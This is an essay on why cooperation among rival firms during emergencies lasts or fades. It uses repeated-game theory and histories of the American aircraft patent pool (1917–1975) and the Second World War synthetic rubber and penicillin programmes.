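# Does cooperation between rival firms outlast the emergency that produced it?

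## Why rivals cooperate in an emergency, and what it means for cooperation to last

Emergency cooperation is an agreement or joint practice among competing firms that begins because of a crisis, such as a war, an industrial disaster, a bank run or a pandemic. It can last for decades. American aircraft makers pooled their patents in July 1917, a few months after the United States entered the First World War, and kept the pool until 1975. Other commitments weaken sooner. Moderna, which makes a COVID-19 vaccine, promised in October 2020 not to enforce its patents against rival vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues", but it revised the pledge within two years, and Contreras (2022), in *No Take-Backs*, accused the company of trying to renege.

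The definition covers only rival firms, so a carmaker that helps its own supplier through a flood does not count. The crisis must also have caused the cooperation, which leaves out trade bodies and joint ventures that the same firms would have set up anyway.

Four kinds of cooperation meet both conditions. The easiest to start is sharing information, such as trial results or accident reports. *The COVID-19 Pandemic*, an article on integrity in research, describes scientific teams posting results on public servers long before publication, where competitors could read them. Another is a patent pool, in which several owners license their patents to one another, and sometimes to outsiders, on common terms. A third is pooled production, in which one firm makes another's product, as some vaccine makers did during the pandemic. The fourth, a patent pledge, requires only one firm to act, by publicly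 promising either to license its patents freely or not to enforce them. Management scholars call collaboration between competing businesses "coopetition", and according to *How is COVID-19 altering the manufacturing landscape?*, a literature review, it helped manufacturers find scarce materials and avoid running out of stock.

Rival firms also cooperate by accepting the same safety standards, and sometimes the same inspectors, usually after an accident at one firm has damaged confidence in all of them. The last kind of cooperation is mutual restraint, in which each firm agrees not to do something that would benefit it, as when banks promise not to pull their money out of a country during a panic.

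Each kind of cooperation breaks down differently. A firm cannot take back information it has shared, so it defects by sending less next time, or sending it late, and its partners may not notice. A patent owner defects openly, by suing. Breaches of safety rules happen inside a plant, where only an inspector will find them. Mutual restraint is the most vulnerable to defection, because the first firm to break it often gains most and the others must follow quickly or bear the loss. It also most resembles a cartel, an agreement among rivals to raise prices or limit output.

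### Survival in form and survival in substance

An agreement survives in form if the organisation or the agreement itself still exists after the emergency. Charters, membership lists, renewals and dissolution orders show whether it does, and usually the exact date it ended if it does not. An agreement survives in substance if the firms still do what they agreed to do, at some cost to themselves. Showing this requires evidence of what the firms did, such as patents licensed to rivals, plants inspected and repaired, or loans left in place.

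It is hard to establish that a firm gives something up to cooperate. A company that publishes safety data because a regulator demands it, or because publication is good advertising, would do so without an agreement. The best available check is to compare the firm with similar firms that never joined, or with its own conduct before the crisis. Cooperation and the formal arrangement behind it also don't always end together. An association can keep holding annual meetings after its members have stopped sharing anything of value, and engineers at rival companies can keep telephoning one another after the agreement that introduced them has lapsed. Even the aircraft pool needs careful reading as an example of survival, because its members substantially amended the 1917 agreement in 1928, so the terms that ended in 1975 were not the original ones.

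Cartels offer a rough yardstick for what counts as lasting cooperation, because they too are agreements among rivals and, where they are illegal, no court will enforce them. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed a wide range of cartel studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and put the average life at about five years, with one cluster of short-lived cartels and another of long-lived ones. Emergency cooperation should be timed from the end of the emergency, since a three-year agreement in a three-year pandemic has not outlasted the emergency.

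### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard tool for thinking about why such agreements hold or fail is a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation devised in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the name with a story about two robbers held in separate cells. The prosecutor offers terms under which each robber gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does. Both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

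Two firms can take the place of the robbers. Each year each firm learns something about the hazards of a technology they both use, and chooses whether to share it (cooperate) or keep it (defect). If both share, each earns R, the reward. If neither shares, each earns P, the punishment. If only one shares, the other gets its rival's knowledge without giving any in return and earns T, the temptation, while the firm that shared earns S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each firm then earns more by defecting, whether its rival shares (T rather than R) or not (P rather than S). So both defect and earn P, though both would have preferred R.

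Repetition can change this, because a firm that defects today may pay for it later. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a firm puts on the next period: at d = 0.6, a dollar of next year's profit counts as 60 cents now. Suppose that each firm shares until its rival defects, and after that never shares again. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. A firm that keeps the agreement can expect

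R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A firm that breaks it collects T once and P ever after, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a firm gains this year by defecting. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the firm loses in every later year. Cooperation therefore needs patient firms, a small gain from defecting, or low profits without cooperation.

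An emergency can supply the last two. The table shows one firm with d = 0.6 in three situations. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | T | R | P | Threshold for d | Worth of keeping the agreement | Worth of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 |
| Afterwards | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Afterwards, with a penalty of 3 on a defector | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 |

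During the emergency, P is 0 because firms that all face the crisis alone earn nothing. The threshold is 0.2, well below the firm's d, so cooperation holds. When markets recover, firms can again win customers with private knowledge, so T rises to 8. Ordinary competition also becomes tolerable, so P rises to 3. The threshold rises to 0.8, above the firm's d, and the agreement fails.

The payoff from mutual cooperation, R, is still 4, as it was in the crisis, and still exceeds the 3 that each firm gets from mutual defection. The agreement fails because T and P both rose. If only one had risen, the threshold would have been 0.5 and the agreement would have held. A penalty of 3 on any firm that defects while the agreement is in force lowers T back to 5, and cooperation holds again, though narrowly, with a total payoff of 10 against 9.5 for defecting.

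Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each firm expects the other to defect, both will, however patient they are. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 experimental papers with 2,415 participants, most of whom played games in which a random draw after each round decided whether play continued. By the seventh game, 14 percent of players cooperated in the first round where the condition did not hold. Where it held, 49 percent did, so about half still defected.

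Much of the gap comes from doubt about the other player, which makes the sucker's payoff, S, matter even though it is absent from the formula. Suppose S is −1 in all three situations and a firm is unsure whether its rival will play Grim or always defect. In the emergency, sharing is the better choice if the firm thinks its rival has more than a one-in-six chance of cooperating. Afterwards, even with the penalty in place, that chance must be more than eight in nine. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where the payoffs left players a wide margin for this sort of doubt, so an agreement that just clears the threshold is fragile. Cooperation was also easier in the experiments than in business, because there were only two players and each could see exactly what the other had done.

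### Why a known end date can weaken cooperation before it arrives

Suppose both firms know their agreement will end after its fifth year. In year five, neither firm can punish the other later, so each faces the one-off dilemma and defects. Both firms expect this in year four, and since cooperating then won't change what happens in year five, they defect in year four too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to year one. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. It applies even to the emergency payoffs in the table, where T is still larger than R.

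People do not stop cooperating at once when they know when a game will end. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play for money. Some played games that they knew would last exactly four rounds. Others played games that continued after each round with a probability of three-quarters, which also gives four rounds on average. In round one, 35 percent cooperated when the end was known, compared with 46 percent when it was not. By round four, cooperation had fallen to 11 percent when the end was known, about the rate in games played only once, compared with 35 percent when it was not.

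Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied how experience changes the way people play. Players learn to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and the first defection comes earlier as they play more games. This shift can be very slow, and in games of more than eight rounds average cooperation rose with practice because players also stopped defecting haphazardly at the start. A distant end date reduces early cooperation less than a near one does.

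Uncertainty about the end date also helps rivals cooperate. Backward induction works only if both sides know which round is the last, each knows that the other knows, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper, proves that a very small departure from this shared certainty is enough to make cooperation possible again. A sunset clause, which ends an agreement or law on a fixed date unless someone renews it, provides this shared certainty in full, but a term such as "while the pandemic continues" does not.

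But a vague ending is also risky, because d depends on the chance that the relationship will continue as well as on patience. A firm that values next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's, and sees a two-in-three chance that the agreement will still be running, has a d of 0.6. If it comes to believe that the chance is only one in five, its d drops to 0.18, below even the emergency threshold of 0.2. Talk of a return to normal can therefore undo an agreement during the crisis. Rival firms usually go on meeting in the same market after an agreement expires and can punish one another there, which limits the damage.

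### What the model leaves out

The payoffs represent fear only as a low P, but in a real crisis fear may also stop managers from weighing the gains of defection, or persuade them that there are none. If R is larger than T, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each wants to cooperate if the other will, so reassurance can sustain cooperation in place of punishment. Some emergency cooperation probably starts this way. But fear can fade while the hazard is still as large as it was, and the temptation to defect then returns.

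Public opinion can act like the penalty in the table, since customers and newspapers remember who hoarded in a crisis. It can also turn against firms that cooperate. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a paper on the aircraft pool's early politics, recounts how critics attacked the pool almost as soon as it formed. "Trust" was the hostile word for a combination of big companies.

Firms also learn about each other, though this does not change the payoffs in the table. In *Through the looking glass*, a study of health care management after the crisis, a medical leader recalled that before COVID-19 "it was each hospital for its own" and thought many hospital boards were now more eager to work together, though interviewees also said that barriers remained. In the model, such experience raises a firm's confidence that its partner will cooperate, and the calculation above shows how much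 an agreement may depend on that confidence once the emergency is over. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied similar reasoning to AI companies, which competition may push to spend too little on safety. OpenAI, where all three worked, listed trust and a larger shared benefit among the factors that make cooperation on safety more likely.

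The two-player game also leaves out newcomers. A firm that enters the market after the crisis has promised nothing, and can benefit from the others' cooperation without contributing. Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating only occasionally breaks up cartels. New entrants and the need to renegotiate when economic conditions change are bigger problems, and they found that cartels with organisations flexible enough to adjust were more likely to survive.

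Finally, a government can change every number in the table. In 1917 American officials offered aircraft makers large orders and threatened to take their patents, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a history of the Wright brothers' disputes. A government can also break up cooperation. Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. In 1972 the Department of Justice sued the aircraft makers' association under that law, charging that the pool had eliminated competition in research.

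## American aircraft makers' patent pool, 1917 to 1975

The aircraft pool grew out of a quarrel over how to keep an aeroplane level. Orville and Wilbur Wright did it by twisting the wings, and their 1906 patent covered any system that moved the outer edges of the two wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder who worked with Alexander Graham Bell's group of experimenters, used hinged flaps instead, and by 1915 all aeroplanes had them.

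The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909, and Orville, by then the surviving brother, won in 1914. Curtiss turned to W. Benton Crisp, the lawyer who had defended Henry Ford against a man with a patent on the automobile. On Crisp's advice, Curtiss made a small change to the flap controls, which forced the Wright company to start its litigation again (Bittlingmayer 1988, *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*).

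Orville Wright then sold his company. Its successor, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 for each aircraft, collected it from some manufacturers and threatened to sue the others. Curtiss received a patent in 1916 and also wanted royalties from the whole industry. Some firms were reluctant to take government contracts because they might be sued. In January 1917, as the United States moved towards war, the secretaries of war and the navy asked the firms to settle.

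The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal body, proposed a patent pool. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, it offered patent owners a royalty of 1.25 percent, while Wright-Martin had asked for 5 percent. Wright-Martin gave way only after Congress passed legislation to condemn the patents, which means taking them with compensation, even without the owner's consent. On 24 July 1917, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, the firms formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run the pool.

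### How the cross-licence worked

The association had eight charter members. Wright-Martin and Curtiss held the two main patents, and the other six were Standard Aircraft, Thomas-Morse, Sturtevant, Burgess, Aeromarine and L.W.F. Engineering. A ninth, Dayton Wright, joined a few months later. Each member let all the others use its patents on aircraft structures, and the pool began with 130 patents. It did not cover engines or instruments. Bittlingmayer suggests this was because one supplier often held all the patents needed for such a part, so rival patent owners were less likely to block one another.

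A member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for each aircraft it built. The association divided the $200 as follows.

| Recipient | While Wright-Martin's payments ran | After they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Wright-Martin | $135 | nothing |
| Curtiss | $40 | $175 |
| The association | $25 | $25 |

Payments to each company stopped when it had received $2 million or when its patent expired, whichever came first. The association used its share to cover running costs and buy patents from outsiders, and returned any surplus to the members.

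The members soon cut the $200 royalty by half, after newspapers attacked it and the secretary of the navy again raised the possibility of condemnation. In return the war and navy departments promised to pay the reduced rate on aircraft that they built themselves or bought from firms outside the pool. When they failed to pay, the association sued the government and won. By 1933 total royalties had reached $4.36 million. The Wright and Curtiss companies had each received their $2 million, which left $360,000 for all the other patent owners together.

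Members also agreed to license every future structural patent to one another. Without this rule, Bittlingmayer argues, the pool would have collapsed, because each firm would have kept its newest inventions out while using everyone else's for free. Most new patents earned nothing. To qualify for a royalty, an invention had to do something new in the field, depart radically from earlier practice, or have cost enough to justify payment. A board of three arbiters decided which patents qualified and how much they earned, and members could not appeal its decisions to the courts. The association's directors chose one arbiter, the claimant chose another, and those two chose the third. Between 1929 and 1935, members brought 159 patents to the board, which refused payment for 87 and made cash awards for 51.

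Any member could leave, but the patents it had already put into the pool stayed there. A firm that left could therefore charge its old partners only for what it invented afterwards, which greatly reduced the gain from leaving.

### Why the members kept it after the armistice

Wartime pools often close when the war ends, as those for synthetic rubber and penicillin did after the Second World War. The aircraft makers rewrote their agreement at the end of 1928, ten years after the First World War, and kept the pool going.

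One reason the pool lasted was that it simplified licensing. Twenty firms that license patents individually form 190 pairs, and each pair may need terms in both directions. When firms cannot agree, they go to court, as Wright and Curtiss had done for years. The pool replaced these separate negotiations and lawsuits with a single agreement that had its own arbiters.

Free sharing could also leave every firm better off than charging royalties. Suppose a firm's patents are worth $100 a year to its rivals, and theirs are worth $100 to it. In Bittlingmayer's example, an owner who charges collects three-eighths of a patent's value in royalties, and the user keeps another three-eighths. The last quarter is lost because no practical price lets everyone who would benefit use the patent. Each firm then earns $37.50 in royalties and gains $37.50, after paying royalties, from using its rivals' patents,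 or $75 in all. If nobody charges, each gains the full $100. Even a firm with better patents than its rivals prefers free sharing as long as their patents are worth more than 60 percent as much to it as its own are worth to them. Firms with much stronger patents needed something extra to stay in the pool, which is how Bittlingmayer explains the payments to Wright-Martin and Curtiss and the arbiters' later awards.

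Membership also became very cheap. When the Curtiss patent expired in 1933, the members' payments fell to a quarter of 1 percent, which covered only the association's operating expenses. In 1935 they fell to an eighth of 1 percent.

New entrants often break up cartels, but they could join this pool, and they did. According to the Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc* (1972), by 1966 the members included all eight of the largest aircraft makers, which did 88 percent of the industry's work by value. The members also changed the pool's scope as technology changed, for example by adding winged guided missiles and leaving out fuel cells and new materials such as plastics.

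The firms also kept selling to the same large customer, the federal government. In 1967 military orders made up $4.4 billion of the $7.9 billion of aircraft work done in the United States. On government contracts a manufacturer could use any patent, whoever owned it, and the owner's only remedy was to sue the government in the Court of Claims. A firm that left the pool to charge for its inventions would have gained little in more than half of the market, so the payoff from defecting stayed low long after the emergency had ended.

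Official approval also helped the pool last. The attorney general cleared it in October 1917, and a presidential commission under Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice, cleared it again. According to one statement to Congress, the pool had undergone at least twenty investigations by 1935. A presidential report that year called the agreement "the very antithesis of monopoly".

Members also kept contributing patents to the pool, adding 303 between 1968 and 1972, about 60 a year. Bittlingmayer examined the three kinds of aerospace patent in which the pool's share was highest: helicopters, devices for altering the arrangement of wings, and control systems. Of the 57 new patents in these fields that were outside the pool, all but one belonged to non-members, such as foreign companies, independent inventors and the federal government. Members therefore held back almost nothing in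 these fields. But choosing the fields where the pool's share was highest favours this result, because withholding patents would have lowered the pool's share and made a field less likely to be chosen.

### The suit and the decree

The Department of Justice filed its complaint on 29 March 1972 against the association and twenty present and former members. It objected to three terms of the 1928 agreement. Members licensed all their present and future aircraft patents to one another. No member could buy rights to an outsider's invention on terms that kept the other members from getting the same rights. The board of arbitration had the final word on whether an inventor received anything.

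Under these rules a company that out-invented its fellow members could not keep the advantage, and it had little to fear if they out-invented it. Donald Baker, speaking about patent pools in 1973, called this kind of agreement "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The complaint also covered inventors who did not make aircraft and had to sell to manufacturers. The department argued that the trade in their patents would have been considerably larger without the agreement. It asked the court to dissolve the association within 60 days and make the members license their pooled patents free to anyone developing aircraft technology.

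The defendants settled before trial. Judge Morris Lasker of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered the final judgment in *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc* on 12 November 1975. Under this consent decree, the firms ended both the association and the cross-licence.

Because the firms settled, the government never had to prove that the pool had slowed research. Bittlingmayer doubts that it did, and points to fierce competition among the members. Douglas's share of the American airlines' fleet rose from zero in 1932 to 93 percent in 1944, then fell to 27 percent in 1965, by which time Boeing had overtaken it. The pool's patents made up only 7.8 percent of all new aerospace patents from 1968 to 1972. These figures show that members still competed for customers, but not how much more the firms would have invented without the pool.

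Evidence from other industries gives the government's theory some support. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, a study of 20 industries that formed pools in the 1930s, estimated that patenting fell by 16 percent after a pool began. The decline came mainly in fields where competitors had pooled patents that could replace one another. Pools may therefore do less harm when manufacturers need the patents in combination, as Bittlingmayer thinks aircraft makers often did.

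Government policy had changed more than the pool had. In the early 1970s the Justice Department kept a list of nine forbidden licensing practices. One was requiring a licensee to hand over patents it obtained later, and the aircraft agreement in effect required this. By 1984 the department had repudiated the list. The members had kept the agreement through 47 years of peace and several later wars, and they gave it up when the government sued.

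### Was there a deadlock in 1917?

In the standard account, the owners of the basic patents could not agree with one another or with the other manufacturers, and the government had to break a deadlock that was holding up aircraft for the war. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that officials invented the deadlock to persuade Congress to authorise condemnation, then used the threat of condemnation to push royalties down. The government was the only buyer that mattered, and the pool let it move technology between its suppliers at almost no cost.

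Much of their case rests on how the patent owners behaved. *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), a summary of their argument published by Oxford University Press, points out that the Wrights licensed their patent early and in every developed market. The Wrights never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing after they won in court, and Curtiss built the leading American aircraft business. Katznelson (2018) lists fast growth in patenting, investment and production, and a rising number of new firms, all of which a real blockade should have slowed. But as *Patent Wars Sidebar* explains, the two researchers also found that the growth before 1917 came in anticipation of war orders. Those orders could have attracted firms despite a serious patent risk.

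The price evidence is stronger. Katznelson and Howells put the Wright royalty in the pool at about 1 percent, in the same year that Congress treated 5 percent as fair for a single patent owned by an enemy. The government seems to have paid less than a willing seller would have accepted. Even Bittlingmayer, who accepts that there was a deadlock, thinks the threat of government action probably explains the modest royalties. Katznelson and Howells also suggest that the low price discouraged invention, since patenting fell and aircraft sales grew little for a decade after 1917. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and the end of the war is a simpler explanation. Military demand collapsed, and by 1920 manufacturers were asking the government for protection from cheap European aircraft left over from the war.

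Barnett (2015), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, takes a third position, concluding from a survey of industries that include cars, oil refining, aircraft and radio that patent owners usually resolve such deadlocks themselves. The car makers, for example, had already pooled their patents after the lawsuit against Ford, and Crisp modelled the aircraft agreement on theirs. But Wright and Curtiss had been in dispute since 1909 and had not settled when the government stepped in.

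Each reading gives a different reason why the pool lasted. If the deadlock was real, it could have returned whenever an aircraft needed patents from several firms, so members had good reason to keep the pool in peacetime, whatever the government wanted. If Katznelson and Howells are right, the firms accepted poor terms because the government, their main customer, could take the patents anyway, and the pool should have lasted only as long as the government supported it. The end of the pool loosely fits this prediction, although the armed forces had wanted the pool in 1917 and the antitrust authorities ended it.

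Neither reading of 1917 explains the pool's last four decades. The Wright patent expired in 1923 and the Curtiss patent in 1933, so neither company was still collecting royalties on the patents at the centre of the dispute. The members went on sharing new patents for another 42 years, nearly all without payment. By then they were sharing because each gained more from the others' inventions than it could have earned by charging for its own.

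## Synthetic rubber and penicillin in the Second World War

American officials organised much more cooperation between rivals in the Second World War than in the First, and most of it stopped within a few years of the war's end. Their largest programme was for rubber. Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled almost all the plantations of Southeast Asia, cutting off 97 percent of the United States' supply of natural rubber. Americans had consumed 781,000 long tons in 1941 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). The national stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 tons, less than ten months' supply at that rate. According to Field (*The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, 2025), no other strategic material had so few alternative sources or substitutes.

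Chemists at I.G. Farben, the German chemical combine, had already developed Buna S, a synthetic rubber suitable for tyres, from butadiene and styrene. Solo (1959), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee, reports that the American oil company Standard Oil of New Jersey had exchanged research with I.G. Farben since the 1920s, and that the two companies divided their joint patents after war broke out in Europe in September 1939. Standard took the rights, including those to Buna S, for the United States and the British and French empires.

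Standard had a plan for an American synthetic rubber industry well before the country entered the war. Jesse Jones, who controlled the main federal lending agencies, cancelled it in February 1941 because he doubted that the emergency justified the expense.

### The rubber pool of December 1941

On 19 December 1941, twelve days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Standard and the four largest tyre makers (Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and United States Rubber) agreed to license their Buna S patents royalty-free and to exchange technical information. Time magazine reported in 1942 that the firms had pooled their patents largely because the Department of Justice had nudged them. The patents went to the Rubber Reserve Company, a federal agency under Jones, which could pass the information to other firms in the programme if they shared their own in return.

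In March 1942 the firms and the government agreed on a common recipe for the new rubber, which they called GR-S, for government rubber-styrene. Because every plant then made the same product, engineers at one could use what engineers at another had learned, and a tyre maker could take rubber from any plant.

The government paid for the plants and owned them. Field puts the cost at about $700 million to build 51 plants and $2 million a day to run them. Rubber, oil and chemical companies operated the plants under contract. Rubber Reserve covered the companies' costs and paid them a fixed fee for each pound they made.

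Further agreements in 1942 covered butadiene, styrene and the blending of the finished rubber. The government had also seized the Buna S patents as German property, which Standard disputed. The two sides settled in 1943, when Standard gave Rubber Reserve a free licence for the life of the patents. Rubber Reserve could then give permanent free licences to any company that joined the war programme and licensed its own patents in return.

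These agreements let companies start up complex plants without first negotiating with every patent owner. Solo is much more critical of the exchange of information. The exchange worked well enough among a few large firms that sat on the same committee. For butadiene and styrene, which involved more companies, all requests went through a single technical adviser, who also arbitrated patent disputes, served as Rubber Reserve's only technical consultant and directed a research institute in Pittsburgh part-time. To request data, a company had to know that a rival held them and justify each request.

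The royalty system also gave firms a reason to ignore what they learned. Rubber Reserve paid each butadiene maker an eighth of a cent a pound, or $125,000 on 100 million pounds a year, and the maker owed this money to whichever companies owned the processes it used. An operator using only its own patents kept all of it. An operator that switched to a rival's cheaper process owed the rival a share and gained nothing from the savings, because the government covered production costs. Most of the butadiene royalties went to four companies: Standard, Shell, Phillips Petroleum and Universal Oil Products.

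### What the rubber plants produced

The United States made little synthetic rubber in 1941 or 1942. In July 1942 the finished plants at Goodyear and Goodrich were running at a tenth of capacity for lack of butadiene, according to a Justice Department memorandum that Solo reprints. That summer President Roosevelt appointed the Rubber Survey Committee under the financier Bernard Baruch. It asked for more plants, including some near the grain states to make alcohol, another source of butadiene. The committee wanted 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1943, but the plants made 217,235, a little over a third of that.

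Butadiene output shows how quickly the programme grew after that. The figures are in short tons of 2,000 pounds.

| Year | Butadiene from alcohol | Butadiene from petroleum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 129,685 | 27,750 | 157,435 |
| 1944 | 361,731 | 195,874 | 557,605 |
| 1945 | not given separately | not given separately | 575,482 |

The 1945 output was enough for about 725,000 long tons of GR-S, more than nine-tenths of the amount of natural rubber Americans used in 1941.

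Sharing patents did little to solve the main problem of 1943, which was a shortage of equipment, labour and raw materials. The petroleum-based plants competed for all three with factories making aviation fuel. Synthetic rubber also didn't end the danger of running out of natural rubber, since manufacturers had to blend the two in almost every product. Stocks of natural rubber fell to 93,650 tons at the end of 1944. Field estimates that it would have cost the government about $780 million to buy and store enough natural rubber before the war to replace all the wartime synthetic output. Building the synthetic rubber plants and running them for two years cost about $2.16 billion.

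### How the rubber firms stopped sharing

After the war the government still owned the plants, because it could not find buyers for most of them, and the same companies went on running them. The firms nevertheless pressed for an end to the sharing agreements. Congress ended the GR-S agreement in 1946, and the free licences did not cover anything the firms invented after 2 March that year. Outsiders had to pay a royalty to license what the firms invented with their own money between then and the end of March 1949. The styrene agreement ended in 1948 and the agreements on butadiene and on butyl, a specialty rubber, in 1952.

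Solo thinks the firms wanted to build up private knowledge before the government sold the plants. Each company could also fit its own patented processes into the plant it ran, which would make the plant harder for anyone else to buy and use.

Rubber Reserve opposed ending the agreements because it relied on the operating companies for technical progress. It tried to restore the sharing through research contracts. By the end of March 1949 every company that ran a GR-S plant had agreed to make its discoveries about general-purpose synthetic rubber freely available to the government, even discoveries from research the company had paid for itself. By the middle of 1952 the government had spent $40.9 million on rubber research, of which $24.4 million went to companies and $12.9 million to universities.

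The arrangement formally survived, but the history of cold rubber shows how little of it remained in practice. Chemists knew before the war that rubber made at low temperatures wears better. Goodrich held nine patents on the process, put them all into the wartime pool and proposed making cold rubber from the start, but officials refused because refrigeration machinery was scarce. After the war Goodrich did not pursue the process. Its researchers told Solo that their government contract gave them no way to profit from it. Phillips Petroleum, which had no research contract and hoped to enter the business later, took up German work on the process and developed it through the pilot stage. The government programme adopted the process only in 1949.

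Emmet Pfau, a young Goodrich chemist, worked out that adding oil to a tougher rubber could make a better tyre tread and cut raw material costs by perhaps 20 percent. Goodrich's managers were not interested, and Pfau moved to General Tire, which ran a plant for the government but had no research contract. If General had used the process in that plant, it would have had to disclose it. Instead it developed the process in Canada with Polymer, a for-profit company owned by the Canadian government, and they began selling the rubber in 1951. General also tried to sell the process to the American programme without revealing how it worked. Officials paid another tyre maker to develop a rival version.

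Solo found that these two advances, and nearly all the other important ones of the period, came from four companies outside the government's research contracts: General, Phillips, Dow Chemical and Polymer. The government later brought General and Phillips into the programme, and Solo found no significant development from either after that.

This is close to the best available test, which is to compare participating firms with similar firms that stayed out. Official reports in 1953 and 1955 also named cold rubber and oil-extended rubber as the main advances, so Solo did not simply choose the cases that fitted his argument. But the comparison includes only four outsiders, and the Goodrich researchers had reason to blame their contract for their own inaction.

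Peter Morris, a historian of chemistry, partly agrees. In *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, he judged the effort ultimately a failure but thought that such government programmes are far better at improving existing products than at creating new ones. Solo credited the programme with even less, because he traced most of the improvements to outsiders too. The blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things, in *Government in science synthetic rubber* (2012), quotes a passage in which Morris wrote that firms gained nothing from breakthroughs they would have to share with competitors. Universities came to see the programme as an easy way to pay for research and graduate students.

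### The sale of the plants

Congress authorised the sale in 1953. A three-member commission received proposals from 35 prospective buyers, but Solo reports very little competitive bidding. Only Standard and its affiliates bid for the butyl plants. The operating companies already had the trained staff, and outsiders had to assume that these companies also had unpublished research. The commission recommended the sales in January 1955, and the plants passed into private hands that year.

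Six months after the sale, Goodyear, Goodrich and Firestone each announced that they had made a synthetic rubber with nearly the same composition and properties as natural rubber. This had been the main goal of the government's research from the start, because heavy truck and aircraft tyres still needed natural rubber. Goodrich obtained a patent, and the Department of Justice sued, arguing that the Goodrich research contract covered the discovery and that buyers of the government plants could therefore use it free of charge.

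Solo presumes the companies had done the work in secret while taking government money for other research. The timing and the surprise at the news support this, but neither proves that a firm had a finished process before the sale. Three companies working on the same problem could have reached an answer at about the same time.

The sharing then formally ended as well. The government did not renew its research contracts with the companies. An advisory commission recommended ending the remaining rubber programme, which was costing about $1 million a year, in June 1956. In 1957 the government sold its rubber laboratories in Akron, Ohio, to Firestone for about $760,000. They had cost a little over $2 million to build.

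### Penicillin for the armed forces

Penicillin was scarce because nobody knew how to make it in quantity. Alexander Fleming, a London bacteriologist, had described the penicillin mould's effect on bacteria in 1929, and a group at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain had purified enough penicillin to show that it cured infections. British factories were busy with war work, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States in the summer of 1941.

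According to NDHI's *Medical Innovation*, a short case study, the two persuaded several American companies, including Merck, Squibb, Pfizer, Lederle and Abbott, to commit to mass production of penicillin in December 1941, just after Pearl Harbor. In 1942 Merck, Squibb and Pfizer formed a smaller pact to share what they learned about making the drug. The government then widened the exchange. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated wartime science, paid universities to solve production problems. Scientists at the Department of Agriculture developed a liquid in which the mould grew well. The War Production Board, which directed war industry, helped companies pay for equipment.

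Albert Elder, who coordinated the programme, asked all the producers to share their methods freely. According to Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021), he thought a single producer might find an improvement large enough to meet the country's whole need if every plant adopted it. A company that made such a discovery would also have given up the most by sharing it, and Merck, Pfizer and Squibb were reportedly reluctant to reveal everything.

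Accounts differ on how willing the companies were to cooperate. *Alexander Fleming*, a medical history article, describes an unprecedented free exchange among more than twenty companies. Sampat (2015), in *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals*, says that the government forced firms to exchange technical information, some of it patented. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* describes officials compelling private companies to license their penicillin patents to the government. Both descriptions could be accurate, since companies may exchange information freely once they know their rivals must do the same.

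In 1941 a millilitre of raw penicillin contained about 4 units of the drug, a unit being a measure of its strength against bacteria. By 1944 it contained about 900. Early in the war, doctors recovered penicillin from patients' urine to use it again. Manufacturers prepared 2.3 million doses for the Normandy landings in June 1944, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*.

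Companies also made money from penicillin, although nobody held a patent on the drug itself, because they had subsidies, technical help and a guaranteed buyer. The government at first dealt with a few firms and later bought from any company that could make the drug, so newcomers benefited from methods that the early producers had worked out.

### Protection from antitrust law

Firms that compare production methods and plan output together would normally risk prosecution under antitrust law. In June 1942, Congress allowed exemptions in section 12 of the Small Business Mobilization Act. The chairman of the War Production Board could ask rival firms in writing to act together. If he then consulted the attorney general and certified to him that the war required the joint action, nobody could prosecute or sue the firms for it under the antitrust laws. The penicillin exchange also ran through the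 War Production Board.

A wartime certificate barred lawsuits over conduct that an official had requested or approved. This was stronger protection than the aircraft pool's clearance in 1917, which did not stop the government from suing in 1972. But the certificate covered no other conduct, and Congress granted the power to issue certificates as a temporary measure.

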